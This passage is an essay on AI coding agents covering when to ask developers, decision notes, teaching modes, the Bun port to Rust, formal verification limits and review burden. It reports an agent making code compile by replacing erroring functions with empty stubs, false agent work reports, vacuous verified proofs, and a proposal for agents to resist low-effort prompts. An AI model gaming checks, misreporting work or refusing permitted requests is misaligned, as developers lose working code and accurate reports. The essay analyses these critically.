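A simple rule can help. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is not what the developer wants, *H* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, including the cost of reversing it, and *q* the cost of interrupting the developer. If the developer would give the right answer, asking is worthwhile when

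*p* × *H* > *q*, or equivalently when *p* > *q* ÷ *H*.

This is the earlier rule for checking code, applied to the agent's uncertainty about the developer's wishes. Suppose an interruption takes five minutes of the developer's time, including getting back to other work.

| Decision | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable inside one function | 2 minutes | Never worth asking |
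| Add a dependency | 20 hours, once other code relies on it | About 0.4%, or 1 in 240 |
| Delete a database table | 200 hours, with no backup | About 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400 |

The agent should rename a variable without asking, unless the name is part of an interface that other companies' programs use, because the new name would break those programs. That change looks the same in the diff as an ordinary rename, but reversing it could take days and involve people the developer has never met.

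Instead of asking about a dependency, the agent can add the package and tell the developer, which takes less of the developer's time when a wrong guess is unlikely. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the developer reads the message. A wrong guess then loses 30 minutes if the developer reads it and removes the package the same day, and 20 hours if the developer misses it. If the chance of a wrong guess is 1%, perhaps because the company's other projects already use the package, the average loss is about 3 minutes (1% × (75% × 30 minutes + 25% × 20 hours)), which is less than the time lost to an interruption. If the chance is 20%, the average loss is over an hour, so the agent should ask.

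An agent would need to be almost certain to justify removing the table. Agents probably can't judge their own certainty that finely, and those in Ji's experiment hardly became more cautious when a mistake would have wide effects. It is safer not to rely on the agent's estimate, so the agent should ask first, however sure it seems, unless the developer has clearly asked for that table to be removed.

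*Executing Actions with Care*, an unofficial and unverified copy of instructions for Claude Code, similarly states that pausing does little harm, while an unwanted action can do a great deal, and that approving an action once does not authorise it in every context. The point about approval is sound. A single pause does little harm, but each extra question also makes the developer likely to read the next one less carefully. An agent should therefore not ask about anything the developer has already settled and, where it can, should ask its remaining questions together at the start.

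The rule also assumes that the developer thinks before answering. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the developer wants to keep the table. If the agent deletes it without asking, the average loss is 4 hours. If the developer catches the mistake only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, asking reduces the average loss only to about 3.5 hours. It would help to replace "Delete orders_old?", which invites a quick yes, with a question like "Does the finance team still use orders_old? Nothing in this project does." The developer may know the answer, and the agent can't see it.

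The agent can also lower *H*, for example by renaming the table and waiting a month before proposing to delete it. If something breaks in the meantime, restoring the old name takes minutes. This is often more useful than asking, because it still protects the data if the developer answers without thinking.

### Decision notes

For choices that don't justify an interruption, the agent can leave a short decision note with the finished work. It should contain the assumptions the agent made, the alternatives it rejected and why, and what it did not test. After adding a password reset to a website, for example, an agent might write:

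> I assumed outsiders shouldn't be able to find out who has an account, so every address gets the same message. I didn't use the company's login service because I couldn't find its settings in this project. I haven't tested expired links or sending through the live email server.

Each sentence gives the developer something to act on. If they know where the login service's settings are, most of the new code is unnecessary. They can also see that someone still has to test an expired link. They might have missed both points if the note had only described the new feature and reported that the tests passed.

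A reasoning trace might contain the same information, but the developer would have to find it among abandoned plans and details that won't matter later. Traces also often leave out what influenced an answer. A note is shorter and is supposed to be written for the reader. Providers also have less reason to hide it, since three sentences about a login service would do little to help someone copy the model.

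The trace has one advantage over a note, which is that it may include decisions the agent didn't recognise as decisions and so left out of the note. For example, if the model briefly considered limiting repeated reset requests and moved on, the trace might mention this when the note does not. That is a poor reason to read thousands of words about a routine change, so a note can replace the trace in everyday work, but it could be a good reason after a serious failure.

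Notes can also be false, like the work reports that Yang and colleagues examined. The developer can check most of this note against the action log and the project files. They can't easily check whether the missing settings were the agent's real reason for writing its own code, but they can usually ignore that question and decide whether the reason is good.

A note that argues for the agent's choice may lead developers to neglect what they know, as the visible reasoning did in Chen's hiring experiment. The note should therefore name the fact that would change the decision, so that developers can easily disagree. In the example, that fact is the location of the settings.

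### Teaching modes and "lazy" prompts

A teaching mode is meant to leave developers better able to do the next piece of work themselves, while a note helps them judge a single piece. The agent might explain a concept before using it, give hints instead of a solution, or leave a short function for the developer to write, as in the learning style Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2025.

Balepur and colleagues found that students who copied the task's requirements into their prompts tended to understand less of the resulting code. They therefore suggest that an agent could respond to a low-effort prompt by nudging the user to review their code and rewrite the request in technical terms before the agent proceeds. This would require a classifier that recognises such prompts and a model trained not to proceed immediately.

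The best argument for some resistance from the agent is that people don't always do what they think is wise. One student in the experiment rarely reviewed the agent's edits despite believing this would be "detrimental in the long run". Another said they "didn't have to think at all". The first student might, on reflection, have welcomed an agent that slowed them down.

Among the other students, one asked what the point of learning was "when the AI can build it out for you", and another called the restricted chatbot "totally useless". Withholding code from these students to improve their understanding would be paternalistic, since they know what they are giving up and have chosen to do so. Balepur and colleagues accept that productivity alone may be enough for a personal project built for fun, but they want developers to have the option of an agent that supports understanding.

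The proposal also has practical problems. Copying accounted for about 79% of the prompts, so an agent that objected each time would have interrupted most requests. Copying is also sometimes reasonable, since pasting in a carefully written specification gives the agent exactly what the team agreed, and rewording it could introduce mistakes. A developer who wants to avoid thinking could get around the objection by having another model rewrite the prompt.

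The charge of paternalism is weaker when other people would bear the harm. If a developer doesn't understand the code that stores patients' records, the risk falls on patients who never agreed to it. That doesn't mean the model should decide how much the developer must learn. The employer knows who will maintain the system and can require an explanation before anyone merges the code. An agent could enforce that rule openly. If it resists without explaining why, the developer can't tell whether the resistance comes from company policy or the model's assessment of them.

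For most developers, a teaching mode they turn on themselves seems better than an agent that resists by default. Balepur's chatbot users rated the option of switching between the two tools 4.1 out of 5, slightly higher than the agent alone. Someone who wants to learn a new framework could choose hints at the start of the week, when they have time to think about it, and the agent could remind them of that choice when they ask for the whole solution on Friday. If they then say the deadline matters more, the agent should write the code.

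## Must a person still understand the code?

A developer who turns off a teaching mode gives up some understanding to save time, which is worthwhile if nobody will need that understanding. Two projects in 2026 strengthened the case that nobody will. In one, agents rewrote a large program in 11 days. In the other, they proved that test programs for 123 open-source libraries cannot crash under stated conditions. Both projects produced far more text than anyone could read, but both started from something that already showed what the software should do. Most new software has nothing like that, so someone still has to know whether it does the right thing.

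### The case for leaving code unread

Developers already depend on a lot of code they have never read. They seldom look at the instructions a compiler produces or the code inside the libraries they use. They trust compilers and libraries because many other people use them and somebody fixes the faults. If an agent's code works, and another agent can repair it when it breaks, it seems reasonable to trust that code without reading it too.

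Reading is also slow, and people miss a lot even in code as short as the assertions in Kaufman's experiment. Tests can cover many cases quickly, and formal verification can cover every input a written specification allows, by proving mathematically that the program meets that specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A faulty proof does little harm, because a small program called a proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, thinks engineers have become interested in verification partly because agents leave a gap in people's understanding of programs.

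### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The work went roughly as follows:

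1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. Two more agents looked for faults in each translation, and another applied the corrections.
4. Agents fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler had reported.
5. Agents fixed failing tests until the whole test suite passed on six platforms.

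The reviewing agents did not see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code, because Sumner expects that agent to be biased towards getting its own code accepted. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

The finished change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would take about 2,000 hours to read them, or roughly a year of full-time work. Sumner read the guide, compared much of the Rust code with the Zig code, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences. Most of the assurance came from the test suite, which makes nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. Before merging the change, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running.

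By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and the team had fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found a version number in his copy that supports this. Other users had only a preview when Sumner published these figures, so more faults may have appeared later.

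Two of the faults show how far reading the code could have helped. In one, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests passed, but real projects hit the limit. A comment beside the value marked it as a stand-in, so someone who read that line would probably have noticed the problem. In the other, a line of Rust looked almost the same as the Zig line it replaced, but the Rust compiler leaves that kind of line out of release builds. A reader could have compared the two lines carefully and still missed the difference.

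### Why a port is easier than new software

An agent porting a program can answer nearly every question about behaviour by running the old version, for example to find out what should happen when a file is empty. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions. The team's knowledge carried over too, because the new code follows the old code closely and Sumner had written the first version by hand.

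New software lacks this kind of reference. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to add partial refunds. A customer buys two £50 items with a £10 discount, pays £90, and returns one item. The shop could refund £50, the item's listed price; £45, which splits the discount equally; or £40, if the discount applied only to people who bought two. Once someone has chosen the rule, a test can check that the code follows it. But if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests may pass with an amount the shop never intended.

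### What the proofs cover

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to try to make it fail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, no input can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

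OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Nobody has to read those lines, because a proof checker verifies them. The method may soon apply more widely. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs, though Leip's company sells security services.

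This is good evidence that people can stop reading some code for memory errors. However, nobody had to decide what each library was for, because almost every program should avoid crashing. A program that refunds £50 instead of £45 doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

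A proof can rule out logic bugs if someone states the rule the code must follow. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved that decompressing a compressed file under 1 GB returns the original data. That theorem would also be true of a program that returned every file unchanged, without compressing it. The other proofs about lean-zip cover more, but someone relying on them would need to know what they state.

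*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip with more than 105 million fuzzing runs. The runs exposed no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did expose a crash in the part that reads archive files, which the proofs did not cover, and a memory error in the runtime, the underlying software that the proofs assume is correct.

### What someone still has to know

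The best argument against leaving code unread is that a person must still know whether the specification is right, what the tests omit, and what to do when the system fails in a way nobody planned for.

A program can pass verification and still be wrong if the specification requires too little. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. The verifier will accept a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

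*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between verification and correctness in programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. When Claude used a method from earlier research, the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on one set of problems, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separate specification, and 94.7% didn't state any required result. The example in the prompt didn't state one either, so these figures are mainly a reason not to read "99.1% verified" as "99.1% correct". The paper's stricter method tied every proof to a specification, but 11.5% of verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

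People who work on verification make the same point. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny used Claude to describe some of Anthropic's code formally and got 16 pull requests fixing real bugs. They argue that this result doesn't establish whether the code is correct, and that the hard part is now writing the specification. Their company sells verification, so it benefits if writing specifications requires experts. But Wayne (2026), who teaches and advocates these methods, also warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that people need a property to check before they can verify it.

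A person needs similar knowledge to recognize what the tests omit. During the Bun port, Sumner asked for all the components to compile, and Claude made them compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner didn't need to study each function to see that this was useless, because he knew why he wanted the code to compile.

Agents are good at repairing faults that something has already detected. The compiler listed Bun's 16,000 errors, and failing tests identified many of the others. But if the shop has been refunding the wrong amount for a month, someone has to notice, then decide whether to suspend refunds and whether to ask customers for money back. An agent could find the faulty line faster than any person, so the person in charge may not need to know that line. They still need to know which other systems use the refund records, or they can't judge whether the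 proposed repair is safe.

### How far the compiler analogy goes

A compiler's input language has defined rules. If a C program adds two numbers, the rules determine what the result must be, so anyone can tell whether the compiler got it wrong. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert, which showed that researchers could prove a realistic C compiler correct. Nobody could prove that an agent responded correctly to "add partial refunds", because the request could mean at least three different refund amounts.

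A compiler should produce a program with the same behaviour each time it receives the same source code and settings, whereas an agent may choose a different design on a second attempt or after a model upgrade. Making agents repeatable would help people reproduce faults, but it wouldn't ensure that they interpret requests correctly. A repeatable agent could, for example, refund £50 every time when the correct amount is different.

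Trust in compilers and libraries also depends on their other users. When one company finds a bug in a popular compiler, everyone can get the fix. Code that an agent wrote for one company has no other users to find its bugs. This is a reason for agents to use established libraries where they can, and for people to pay more attention to the code that is unique to their project.

The biggest difference between compilers and coding agents may be what developers keep. With a compiler, they keep the source code and recompile it after each change, so they never have to edit the output. Most developers who use an agent keep the generated code and lose track of the conversation that led to it. The code is then the only complete record of what the software does, so the next person or agent has to work from it. A team that maintains a detailed specification and regenerates the code from it would come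 closer to using a compiler.

The analogy works best for cases like the Bun port, where the input was a program in a defined language. Even there, the 19 faults suggest that agents were not yet as dependable as a good compiler, although tests and repairs made the result usable.

### Who has to understand it instead

If developers don't understand the changes they submit, reviewers often have to work them out instead. Baltes and colleagues compare this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource and everyone suffers when it runs out. The shared resources here include reviewers' time, the quality of the codebase and trust between colleagues.

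Suppose a developer saves three hours by submitting generated code without studying it, and two reviewers each spend an extra two hours on it. The team has lost an hour overall. If the company rewards developers for the number of changes they submit, the developer still has an incentive to do it again.

In the posts the researchers analysed, one team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. One reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Some developers could not explain their own changes. In open-source projects, volunteers carry much of this burden. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for security bug reports after AI-generated reports took up their time without producing valid findings.

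These posts can't show how common the problem is, because Baltes and colleagues found them by searching for "AI slop", a phrase people use mainly to complain. They also collected the posts in September 2025, before the current models existed. Better models may produce fewer bad changes, but they could also produce more changes that look right and need careful reading, so reviewers would not necessarily have less work. The argument about incentives depends less on the model. Baltes and colleagues suggest that companies act on it by judging developers partly by the review effort, defects and repeated work their changes cause.

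### Taking responsibility for AI code

Anyone who submits a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must review all the AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for that code, according to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page. AI agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. An assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, unless it is trivial, then write and test a fix and state what it could not test. It must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

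Contributors also have to disclose that they used AI. The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 asked them to name the agent and model in an "Assisted-by" line. In July, Brauner (2026) shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants*, arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information.

The kernel's rule requires people to review the code but not to show that they understand it. The sign-off covers their right to contribute the code, and they can give it after a quick look. Enforcement is also uncertain. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to write the policy down without committing to enforce it. The rule still sets a high standard for contributors who follow it. One person could not have reviewed all of the Bun port in 11 days,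 because that would have meant reading about 92,000 lines a day.

One organisation's rule, quoted in a post that Baltes and colleagues collected, makes authors the owners of their pull requests and adds that "It is never acceptable to shift responsibility to AI." The rule doesn't require any particular level of understanding. It gives authors a reason to be careful, since they must answer for any fault, but it doesn't help them judge code they can't follow. Having authors explain their code live, as some teams already require, would test their understanding more directly than having them accept responsibility.

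### Four levels of understanding

A person can understand software at several levels, and different risks justify each of them.

| Level | What the person can explain | Risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the software is for, and which results would be wrong | Code that meets its specification and does the wrong thing |
| Design | The main parts, where the data is kept, and why | Choices that are costly to reverse, and failures that spread from one part to another |
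| Interfaces | What each part accepts, returns and guarantees | Broken connections to other programs, and data reaching people who should not see it |
| Lines | What each statement does | Serious harm that tests, proofs or a comparison with an older version would not reveal |

Someone needs to understand the purpose of any software that matters. That understanding is probably enough for a script that will run once on copies of the user's own files. A system that a team will maintain for years also needs people who know its design and interfaces. For the shop's refunds, someone should read the lines that calculate the amount and control who can approve it, but no one needs to read the lines that set the colour of the refund button.

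Tools can sometimes narrow down which lines people need to read. In Rust, programmers have to mark code as "unsafe" if the compiler can't check that it uses memory correctly. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are marked this way. At 500 lines an hour, someone could read those in about 54 hours, compared with 1,560 hours for all the Rust code. But code that calculates a refund, for example, has no such label and could be in any file, so finding it takes some knowledge of the design.

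It is unclear whether people can acquire that knowledge without writing or reading much of the code. Sumner could supervise the port from a distance partly because he had built Bun by hand. Students who used an agent from the start understood their own programs less well. One commenter quoted by Baltes and colleagues called this a "Catch-22", because using AI well takes experience that engineers have until now gained by doing the work themselves. Teams could have newer developers write some of the highest-risk code by hand, with close review, since someone will have to understand that code anyway.
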